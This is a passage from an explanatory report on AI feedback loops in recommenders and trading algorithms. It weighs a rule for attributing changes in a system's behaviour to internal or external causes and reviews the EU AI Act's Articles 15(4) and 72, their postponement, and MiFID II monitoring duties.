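The rule prevents two-thirds of the misattributions to external causes but increases the total number of errors, because most of the changes did have external causes. It is worth using only if missing an internal cause is more than twice as bad as wrongly blaming the system. That may be true for a feedback loop that could crash a market, but probably not for one that recommends cooking videos too often.

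Wrongly blaming the system can do harm. A team might withdraw a good model, or stop retraining one when users' tastes really are changing. A trading firm might shut down an algorithm that was reacting correctly to bad news and be left holding shares it needed to sell.

If a company may be under attack, its engineers also shouldn't have to finish writing about possible internal causes before they defend it. The rule would do less harm if it applied only to the explanation the team finally records.

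### What the law requires

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loops. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, including, where relevant, how they interact with other AI systems.

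These duties would encourage providers to look for loops, but they have gaps. The cooking recommender doesn't obviously produce "biased" outputs, and lawyers could argue about whether a model that engineers replace every Monday "continues to learn". More importantly, the Act's lists of high-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, but not ordinary content recommenders or trading algorithms.

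The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Article 15 and the requirements grouped with it. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

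It is less clear whether Article 72 applies yet. The amendment did not postpone it, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high risk AI systems* treats it as applying to some regulated products since 2 August 2026. But the amendment did postpone the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, so Article 72 arguably has little to apply to yet. According to the law-firm briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The template could include a question about how providers would tell their system's own effects from outside changes.

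Trading firms already have stricter duties. The EU's main financial markets law, MiFID II, requires them to prevent their algorithms from creating or contributing to a disorderly market. Detailed EU rules adopted in 2016 added a yearly review of each firm's algorithmic trading, which the risk function writes up and internal audit checks. British rules require the real-time monitoring, independent risk function and five-second alerts described earlier. These duties make firms watch their algorithms closely and stop them quickly, but a firm that withdrew from a falling market within seconds could meet the monitoring rules without finding out whether its own selling had helped cause the fall.
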